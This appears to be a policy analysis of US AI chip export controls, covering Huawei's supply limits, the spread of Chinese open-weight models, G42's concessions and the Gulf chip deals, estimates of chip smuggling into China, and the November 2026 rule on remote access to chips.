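AI Frontiers predicted in 2025 that Huawei would meet demand at home before exporting AI chips, while Sacks and Huang said exports had begun. The public record so far favors AI Frontiers, though its forecast was wrong in one respect, because Huawei was bidding for foreign contracts while still short of chips for Chinese customers.

Huawei has enough chips to do that on a small scale. The 2,008 chips it offered Egypt are about 0.13 per cent of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Replacing American supply would take far more. Even if the 300,000 chips in the Qatar deal were all H200s, matching their computing power would take about a third of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

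The shortage may also last. Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes and plans to compensate by stacking circuits vertically. Epoch AI reports that the first Ascend chip made this way won't arrive until 2030.

Huawei cannot, at least for now, supply enough chips to fill every gap American companies might leave. But its bid in Egypt prompted the State Department to start trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Egypt therefore improved its bargaining position without buying anything, as the theory of outside options predicts.

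Huawei faces pressure from Washington as well as a shortage of chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break American export rules. It soon removed those words during a dispute with Beijing, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). The Ascend 910C, which Malaysia was considering in September 2026, was one of the chips Washington had singled out. Some buyers may have stayed with Nvidia because they feared American penalties, so Huawei's low exports don't show which chips buyers would choose freely.

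Malaysia could soon provide a better test of whether Huawei can supply buyers that Washington turns away. Since November 2026 many buyers there have needed a licence for advanced American chips. If Washington refuses some of those licences and the buyers go without, Huawei's shortage does protect American influence. But if Huawei finds chips for them, the United States will lose more influence by refusing sales to third countries than Huawei's production figures would lead one to expect.

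### Who runs the data centres

Richardson and colleagues also recorded who operated each data centre. They searched news reports, government announcements and industry sources up to the third quarter of 2024 for projects in 193 countries, and found them in 123. The projects, some only planned, represent about $360 billion of investment. They use investment as a rough proxy for computing power.

| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
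|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | about 0% |
| The host country (excluding China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects but account for about three-quarters of the investment where the operator is known. Among projects with an identified American or Chinese operator, American companies account for all the investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies account for all of it in eight, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. Only five countries have a mix of both.

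The US government has legal power over American companies that run data centres abroad, because international law lets a state regulate its own companies in other countries. American law already requires these companies to hand over data they store overseas. The government might also require them to record who uses their chips, or to stop serving a particular customer. These requirements would cover chips that are already installed, which a ban on new exports can't do.

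Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim some jurisdiction over 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity. They start with the 54 per cent that Synergy Research Group, a market research company, places in the United States, then add 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent. Their estimate for AI data centres is 80 per cent.

Both figures are shaky. Synergy's count covers hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies favour, while the 775 projects include much smaller sites. That sample also badly undercounts China. Chinese operators account for almost none of its AI investment, even counting projects inside China, although China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. The American share of operators is therefore more informative about third countries than about the world as a whole.

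Jurisdiction also doesn't give Washington full control of a data centre, because the host government can make its own claim on it. Richardson and colleagues expect Washington to have to negotiate with that government. If Washington used its jurisdiction, other governments would also have a reason to avoid American operators. Some already want more independence. Malaysia's programme, for example, is meant to give the country more control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). A government with that aim could buy American chips and run them itself. Washington could then still withhold the next shipment, but it would have much less access to what happens inside the data centre.

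### How far Chinese models have spread

Chinese companies do much better abroad with open-weight models than with chips. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers' models had about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in the year to August 2025. American developers' models had just under 16 per cent, and individuals and community groups accounted for much of the rest.

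Download counts are a poor measure of use because a company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times, while a cloud provider can download it once and serve a million people. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, counts the text those models process. Its *State of AI* (2025) found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 per cent of its weekly traffic on average over a year, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Closed models, most of them American, handled the majority. OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers who like to compare models, so they probably try Chinese ones more readily than a bank or a ministry would.

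The best regional figures come from Microsoft, which sells competing services. In January 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia, and that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. American companies mostly don't offer their AI services in those three countries. In Africa, price probably matters more, since DeepSeek's chatbot is free.

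Judging by these figures, the fear that a Chinese company will fill every gap seems better founded for models than for chips. Another copy of a model costs almost nothing, so a Chinese developer can supply Cuba without taking anything from a customer in Shenzhen, while Huawei has to choose which of them gets its chips.

Jin and colleagues provide some evidence on who builds on which models. Researchers at American and Chinese institutions mention Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. American patents, however, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the Chinese models but avoid saying so in legal documents. The 18-month delay in publishing patent applications could explain part of the difference, since DeepSeek became famous only in January 2025.

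Counts of adapted models also depend heavily on which original models an analyst compares. Developers often retrain an open model for a particular task and publish the result. On a public leaderboard with results up to March 2025, Jin and colleagues found 207 models derived from a small version of Qwen and 55 from a Llama model of the same size. For a somewhat larger pair, Llama had 287 and Qwen had 33.

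### Did American controls help Chinese open models?

Jin and colleagues argue that American restrictions made open models more valuable in China. A company that can't count on access to the best chips or American services has good reason to want a model it can run and modify itself. If many companies think this way, they will build on one another's work, and the resulting models will spread abroad.

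Their main evidence is that copying of open language-model projects on GitHub rose around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared language-model projects with other software, which helps to rule out a general rise in GitHub activity. They also compared copying they associated with China with copying they associated with the United States.

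The second comparison is much weaker, because the study infers each copy's country from the time of day it was made. It counts any copy made by hour 17 as Chinese and any later one as American. GitHub's public records use universal time, in which those earlier hours cover the whole working day in India, most of it in Europe and the morning in New York. The study could therefore count a burst of interest in India or Europe as Chinese.

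The division also assigns 18 hours of the day to China and six to the United States. If copying were spread evenly and grew by the same percentage everywhere, the Chinese figure would rise three times as much as the American one. It actually rose about 12 times as much, so the uneven division probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Other events could also have caused the rise. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last set of controls, which gave programmers a strong reason to copy language-model projects. The CHIPS Act is an odd event to include, since it is best known for subsidising American chip factories. The rise in copying also covered projects from any country, so it doesn't show that developers were turning to Chinese models in particular.

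The shift in Chinese research towards saving computing power is weak evidence too, because the study compares numbers of papers and Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall. Comparing the share of each country's AI papers that cover these topics would be more convincing.

Chinese policy had also favoured open-source software before the controls. The government encouraged open innovation in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy and supported open-source communities in the five-year plan it adopted in 2021. Commercial motives may have mattered as well, because giving a model away can help a little-known company find users.

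Jin and colleagues call the relationship an association, and their evidence shows little more than the order of events. A causal link is still plausible, because DeepSeek had to train on weakened chips and worked hard on efficiency, which made its models cheaper for everyone to run. The controls may well have pushed Chinese developers further in a direction they were already taking, but nobody has measured how much further.

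### Chinese models on American chips

Countries with a lot of Nvidia hardware tend to run American models when they use closed ones, though the quality of the models may explain this better than the chips do. For open-weight models, the link between a country's chips and its choice of models is very weak. According to AI Frontiers, many users of Chinese open models are Western companies running them on American chips.

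Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips but run more of them on Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). American hardware therefore helps create models that compete with American ones abroad.

Huang worries that popular Chinese models will draw customers to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek took a step in that direction in September 2026 by publishing software components for Huawei's Ascend chips. One lets developers use the same programming interface on Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, according to Huxiu. Developers still have to tune and test their models on the new hardware, but they have less code to rewrite. This makes them less dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software, though it can't help Huawei much in third countries until the company has more chips to sell there.

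A country that uses Chinese models is also less dependent on China than market-share figures might imply. Suppose a Brazilian bank downloads Qwen and runs it on its own Nvidia chips. Alibaba can't switch the model off or read the bank's questions. It may influence the bank through the political slant of the model's answers, and it can stop publishing new versions. But the bank could replace Qwen with an American open model fairly easily, because common software runs both, and most of the work would be testing and retraining.

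Replacing the chips would cost the bank far more than replacing the Chinese model, so the United States has more influence over the bank than China does. American influence would be stronger still if the bank ran Qwen on an American company's cloud, since Washington could try to order the provider to stop offering the model. China has more influence if the bank uses DeepSeek's own online service, because the bank's questions then go to a Chinese company, which can close the account and has to obey Chinese law. Surveys that count all three arrangements as use of a Chinese model don't measure these large differences in Chinese influence.

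## What buyers have conceded in return for American chips

G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is the clearest reported case of a buyer changing its behaviour to get American chips. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, and American officials worried about what it might pass on. Middle East Eye, citing the Financial Times, reports that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and had helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles.

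### G42's break with its Chinese suppliers

Gulf buyers have faced American restrictions on advanced AI chips since 2023, and G42 came to an understanding with BIS that year. According to AJOT's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE's G42 in Pivot From China*, G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China or face "potentially punitive measures". Washington could also offer the company the best AI chips and an American partner.

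G42 sold its stakes in ByteDance, Honor and the server maker xFusion in November 2023. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* cites a G42 representative as saying that the company also scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The terms reportedly forbid G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armed forces.

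Supply alone doesn't explain these concessions, because G42 kept working with Chinese suppliers before 2023, when it could buy American AI chips without a licence. It announced that it would leave those suppliers only once Washington could block its chip purchases. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company had to "make a choice" and would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips, according to Al-Monitor (2023). "We cannot work with both sides," he said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2024). G42, however, says it had been aligning itself with American partners since 2022.

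The threat worked because the chips were worth keeping. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS researchers that they were willing to leave Chinese AI technology mainly because they thought the United States was ahead. In the formula for leverage, this means G42 had a poor outside option. But Washington may also have threatened more than the loss of chips, which is the only loss the formula counts. A prominent lawmaker wanted sanctions on G42, which could have cut it off from other American partners such as OpenAI and the chip start-up Cerebras. Washington could therefore probably get less from a buyer by withholding chips alone than it got from G42.

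Washington was slow to approve chip sales in return. BIS reportedly approved H100s for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE in late 2024, a year after G42 sold its Chinese shares, and authorised sales to G42 itself only in November 2025. The delay meant the United States gave little for the concession at first, but Huawei used it to tell Emirati officials that the United States was an unreliable partner. One official said the Emirati government hesitated to move further from China until Washington explained what the UAE had to do to earn a better export status.

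G42 seems to have kept its promise about hardware. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had watched Huawei equipment being thrown out, although a G42 representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good part of its value. G42's financial break with China looks weaker. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. The state-owned telecoms company e& still works with Huawei, and as of 2021 it owned 40 per cent of the company that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) warned that the Microsoft partnership could open a back door to China. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever break with China completely, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025).

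The hardware matters more than the shares for chip security, because a stake in ByteDance doesn't give anyone in China access to a data centre in Abu Dhabi. But most of the evidence about the hardware comes from G42 and Microsoft, which both wanted export licences.

### Concessions with an expiry date

G42 has since offered more. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials check that nobody was misusing its chips, according to The National (2026). Two months later the State Department said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the idea, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department added that a secure computing environment G42 had built was already operating.

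In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries that includes many NATO allies. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and G42's subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. BIS cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran, investment in the United States and export controls. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Emirati officials had gone directly to the White House after the war began. Because Washington was partly rewarding military help, the decision is weak evidence of what the United States can obtain by offering chips alone.

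Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the United States got very little in return, with no new security commitments and no visible concession on China or Russia. Washington also gave up the conditions attached to earlier licences, including limits on remote access from China. That loss may have been temporary. The July rule kept the licence requirements that depend on how a buyer uses its chips, and the November remote-access rule adds another for data centres "wherever located", which should cover G42's data centres too.

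G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. To keep it, the two must become American companies or apply again. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies but have made no final decision, according to a Bloomberg report covered in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

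American ownership would be a much larger concession than dropping Huawei, because Washington could then regulate G42 as one of its own companies. But a deadline every year or two makes it hard to finance data centres that take years to pay off, so G42 has a reason to want other suppliers. It told CSIS that it aims to "abstract the silicon away", so that customers needn't care whose chips they use. For now it still depends on Washington, because the alternatives it has turned to, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are also American.

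### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to turn bargains like G42's into a worldwide system. Its AI Diffusion Rule put countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | No national limit |
| 2 | Most others, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the UAE | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with ways to get more |
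| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Refusal by default |

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains how a tier 2 country could get more chips than its cap:

- A buyer could order up to 1,699 H100-equivalents by notifying BIS, and these did not count towards the cap.
- American and other tier 1 companies could build data centres there if they met 19 requirements. An American company had to keep at least half of its computing power at home, and no more than 7 per cent in any one tier 2 country.
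- A tier 2 company could apply for its own allowance, which would have started at about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 and risen to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

To get its own allowance, a tier 2 company had to meet strict security standards, show that it was cutting its supply-chain ties with China and win approval from four federal departments. BIS also "strongly encouraged" it to get an assurance from its government first. G42 had already accepted much the same exchange.

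The national caps were tight, but a vetted company could have had far more chips. BIS's measure of computing power counts new chips' fast 4-bit arithmetic, so CSIS puts the national cap at only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Trump administration later authorised up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 alone, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents by the same measure. That is roughly half of what a vetted company could have had by the end of 2026, so G42 might have done just as well at first under the rule that the Trump administration scrapped.

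Critics said the rule would push countries towards China. David Sacks claimed that Biden's policy had "forced these countries into China's arms", according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The America First Policy Institute complained that it needlessly alienated allies such as Portugal by putting them in a lower tier. CSIS expected tier 2 countries to try for promotion first, but thought some might also jointly build a less advanced AI stack that depended less on Washington. Those countries would have had good reason to use open-weight models, which the rule exempted from its limits on model weights. China was the largest contributor of such models.

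G42's history counts against Sacks's version, because the company dropped Huawei while the Biden administration was delaying licences. Huawei also had little to sell. In mid-2025 it was offering Emirati customers a few thousand older Ascend chips, plus remote access to better systems in China. Some Trump officials took the small offer as a sign of weakness.

The slower drift that CSIS feared would have taken years to show, and the rule didn't last that long. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would drop the rule, which it says it never enforced. Nobody found out whether tier 2 countries would have left their Chinese suppliers to qualify for more chips or looked for ways to do without American ones.

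Dropping the rule also gave Washington fewer chances to ask buyers for concessions. The America First Policy Institute contrasts the Gulf, where exporters faced rigorous reviews, with Malaysia, where most shipments of even the best chips needed no licence. American officials could routinely set terms for G42 until July 2026, when it stopped needing licences, but they could not do so for most Malaysian buyers until November of that year.

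### What Washington got from the Gulf

The Trump administration has negotiated with the Gulf states one at a time.

| Deal | Chips | What Washington obtained |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 | A pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, matching chip shipments dollar for dollar |
| G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, November 2025 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each | Security and reporting requirements |
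| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | Rules on physical and remote access, and identity checks on customers |

In the UAE, Washington used the threat of refusing chips mainly to secure investment. BIS issued the first licences in October 2025, after the Emirates had made concrete plans for matching investment. Until then, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had treated finalised investments as a crucial requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*.

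The promised $1.4 trillion is hard to take at face value. It is about 2.6 times the UAE's annual output of $540 billion (Fortune, 2025), and the Emirates had not broken it down into projects. Some of the investment would surely have come without any chips, because Emirati money was already going into American AI. In January 2025, four months before the deal, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX became one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's plan to build $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States.

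Washington seems to have obtained less on China. It had once planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year for the UAE. According to The Star, when the planned number rose to 500,000, some American officials felt they had not got enough in return, particularly on China. For Qatar, the U.S. Department of Commerce lists security terms but no promise about Chinese suppliers. The department also mentions an economic partnership worth "at least $1.2 trillion", but Trump had agreed that with Qatar 18 months earlier, so it is doubtful that Qatar offered it in return for these chips.

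The security terms could still be worth having if Washington's main aim in the Gulf is to keep Chinese companies from using American chips. Access rules and customer checks serve that aim more directly than a promise to stop buying Huawei's phone networks would.

Democrats suspect that business dealings with the Trump family also helped the UAE get chips. A report by the minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee describes those dealings alongside the Emirates' growing access to chips. Shortly before Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency business. Helberg denied that this had won the UAE anything it could not otherwise have had, arguing that the United States wants to export chips. Nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. If the purchase did help, the chip deal is as much evidence of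 Emirati influence over the American government as of American influence over the UAE.

### Secret terms and missing comparisons

The public knows about BIS's 2023 understanding with G42 only because people familiar with the talks described it anonymously. When the Commerce Department authorised the 35,000 chips, it said in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that both buyers had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not specify them. Washington may therefore have obtained more concessions than the public knows about. Helberg told Congress that when American officials raise concerns about particular dealings with China, the UAE works to address them. If the UAE cancelled a contract for this reason, the cancellation might never become public.

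The CSIS researchers thought the UAE might also have reached a quiet agreement with China. They found it odd that China did not complain when G42 removed its Chinese hardware, since China had retaliated against other countries for similar decisions.

Even a full list of concessions would not show how many were due to the chips. G42 might have dropped Huawei anyway to get Microsoft's money, or because Nvidia's products were better. Separating these motives would require a similar company that wanted American chips but faced no threat of refusal, which would be hard to find because G42's combination of oil money, state backing and Chinese ties is unusual. Reporters also tend to cover large deals and open disputes, so they are likely to miss a government that disliked the American terms and quietly bought fewer chips. The published cases therefore probably make bargaining look more successful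 than it is.

### The American AI Exports Program

Washington also tries to win customers by helping American sellers. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote packages covering the whole AI stack. One aim was to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", according to the call for proposals from the International Trade Administration, the department's export-promotion agency. The order led to the American AI Exports Program, now also called the American SI Exports Program.

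Companies apply as consortia, and each package must include hardware, data, models, security and applications. They submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026, the day BIS released its remote-access rule.

American commercial diplomats will now offer these packages to foreign governments and companies from what Stan calls a "menu". Selected consortia get priority in government-to-government talks, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. This help does not guarantee a licence or loan. The department was due to open a further phase on 30 November, in which a company can apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

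The amount of money available is uncertain. The Export-Import Bank had about $100 billion of unused lending capacity in September 2025, but its chairman planned to use it for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas. The International Development Finance Corporation can invest up to $205 billion over six years, though it has never committed more than $12 billion in a single year. The America First Policy Institute wants the two agencies to reserve up to a quarter of their limits, or about $75 billion, for AI exports.

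Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. They criticise its vague selection criteria and lack of target countries. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) adds that AI companies' worldwide sales channels already seem to work largely well. Companies could therefore take public help they don't need, and officials could claim credit for sales the programme didn't cause. The single-deal phase makes this more likely because a company that already has a buyer can apply.

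The government argues that "America's continued global leadership in AI depends on our ability to export our AI," as William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). In an April 2026 press release, the agency also said it wants "trusted American systems" to underpin the world's digital infrastructure. Supporters can point out, as IFP notes, that only a government has the diplomatic and regulatory means to open foreign markets, though IFP thinks Washington lacks the staff and money to do so everywhere. The America First Policy Institute cites research finding that each dollar of Export-Import Bank investment adds $4.50 to American exports.

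That figure isn't specific to AI and is a poor guide while chips are scarce. If Nvidia can already sell everything it makes, a subsidised sale to Kenya mostly diverts chips from another customer. The programme can still affect which buyers get chips. CNAS (2025) proposed spending public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver, with a focus on "swing markets" where companies may invest too little. Egypt looks like such a case, since the State Department began trying to assemble an American offer only after Huawei had made one.

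The programme could also produce better evidence than the Gulf deals have. By mid-November, the Commerce Department had selected 33 of the 78 applications. If the other 45 consortia go on to sell about as much abroad, official backing probably made little difference. If the selected consortia sell more, the result would be harder to interpret, because officials may have picked the companies that were going to sell the most anyway.

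## Where exported chips end up and who rents them

A chip sold to a company in Malaysia does little for American influence if a Chinese developer ends up using it. Someone may ship the chip on to China, which breaks American law if the chip needed a licence. Or its owner may keep it in Malaysia and rent it to the developer remotely, which was generally legal until November 2026.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

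CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China illegally in 2023. For 2024, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year, though the share could have been from 1 to 40 per cent.

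CNAS estimated the total from press reports about smugglers, not from a count of chips. It gave each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, then calculated the total repeatedly with values drawn at random from those ranges. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS thought these data were probably unreliable.

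Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling up to the end of 2025 in two ways. The first starts from alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold, and gives 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 660,000 and compared it with one by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China.

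| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | hundreds of chips | up to the low thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The later estimates agree partly because they share inputs. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its range for the number of Chinese sellers on CNAS's work.

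Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in known smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. But two countries' records of the same trade often differ for reasons other than smuggling, and these records cover only the route through Malaysia.

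Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025 alone. All the H20s that China bought legally before the April 2025 ban came to about 220,000. If so, enforcement may have affected China's computing power more than Washington's debate over whether to license the H20.

Supporters of selling can reply that a legal supply would put smugglers out of business. Epoch AI saw signs that demand for smuggled chips fell when Washington lifted the H20 ban. But it estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and a developer willing to pay a smuggler for a Blackwell may not settle for an H200.

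### Court cases and the Megaspeed investigation

The alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of them. In the larger case, the US Justice Department accuses several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth arrived there. Epoch AI infers from other passages in the indictment that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

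When Epoch AI published the list in April 2026, prosecutors had not yet proved most of the allegations in court. A plea deal supports one entry, but it covers only 1,776 H100s.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and rented Chinese customers computing power in Southeast Asian data centres. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed sent advanced chips to China. Singapore's government has investigated the company over possible false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia.

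Epoch AI bases its figure for Megaspeed on Bloomberg's reporting. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia checked the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in a warehouse or in another data centre. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none of them.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has changed his account of chip smuggling. In May 2025 he told reporters there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. That same month, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On 3 December 2026 Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang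 Grilled By Senators From Both Parties* (Bourg, 2026) describes how the senators challenged his earlier denials.

Huang said in a written statement that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. These denials are compatible with the "no sell" decision, since a company may stop supplying a customer under investigation as a precaution. Mollman and Feldman report that a Justice Department official told Newsweek the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

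The argument over exports depends more on whether Nvidia can tell who is using its chips. If it can't, a large American market share in Southeast Asia may be less valuable than it looks. Huang told the senators that diversion happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, which built them into systems for data centres and clouds. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said the people using it were "obviously" not Nvidia's customers.

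Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence to help identify where its chips are, but Huang said some customers and countries might not accept it. CNAS proposed that BIS make proof of location a licence condition for foreign owners. Buyers who need a licence would have to accept this requirement, but it would also give Huawei a way to make its own offer more attractive.

The US government was slow too. ABC News reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. BIS also had only $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, while CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases.

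### Why known cases can't give the total

The known cases could overstate smuggling, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. They could also leave out most of the smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 per cent. It based this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

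The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to have been detected. Suppose the known cases account for 130,000 H100-equivalents in China. The total would be about 160,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling had been detected, 520,000 if 25 per cent had, and 1.3 million if 10 per cent had.

A rise in prosecutions over time could mean either more smuggling or better policing, so counting them doesn't solve the problem. A few cases also dominate the list, and removing either Supermicro or Megaspeed would cut its total by more than a third.

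### Renting chips abroad

The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. A Chinese company that couldn't import a Blackwell chip could therefore lawfully rent one in Malaysia.

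Many Chinese developers have apparently used American chips in Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers names ByteDance and Alibaba among those using large volumes of them. According to Hendrix's transcript of the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

The amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent is even harder to estimate than the amount smuggled. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online analysis, estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. That figure is worldwide, and most of the customers aren't Chinese. But if Chinese companies rented even 5 per cent of that capacity, they would have had 450,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025.

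### The November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. A company with a Chinese ultimate parent counts as Chinese, even if it is based in Singapore. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. It already required a licence to ship an advanced chip to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, and letting the same company rent that chip from a nearby data centre made little sense. A model trained on rented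 chips can be just as useful to the Chinese military as one trained on chips the developer owns.

The rule still leaves Chinese companies access to some computing power. Its threshold equals about 760 H100s, counted across all the data centres in a linked group. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 H100s could supply in roughly five months. Today's leading models need far more computing power, so the threshold should hamper the strongest developers most.

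The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power to recommend videos, but the same chips can also train a language model. The exemption therefore works only if data-centre operators know what their customers are running.

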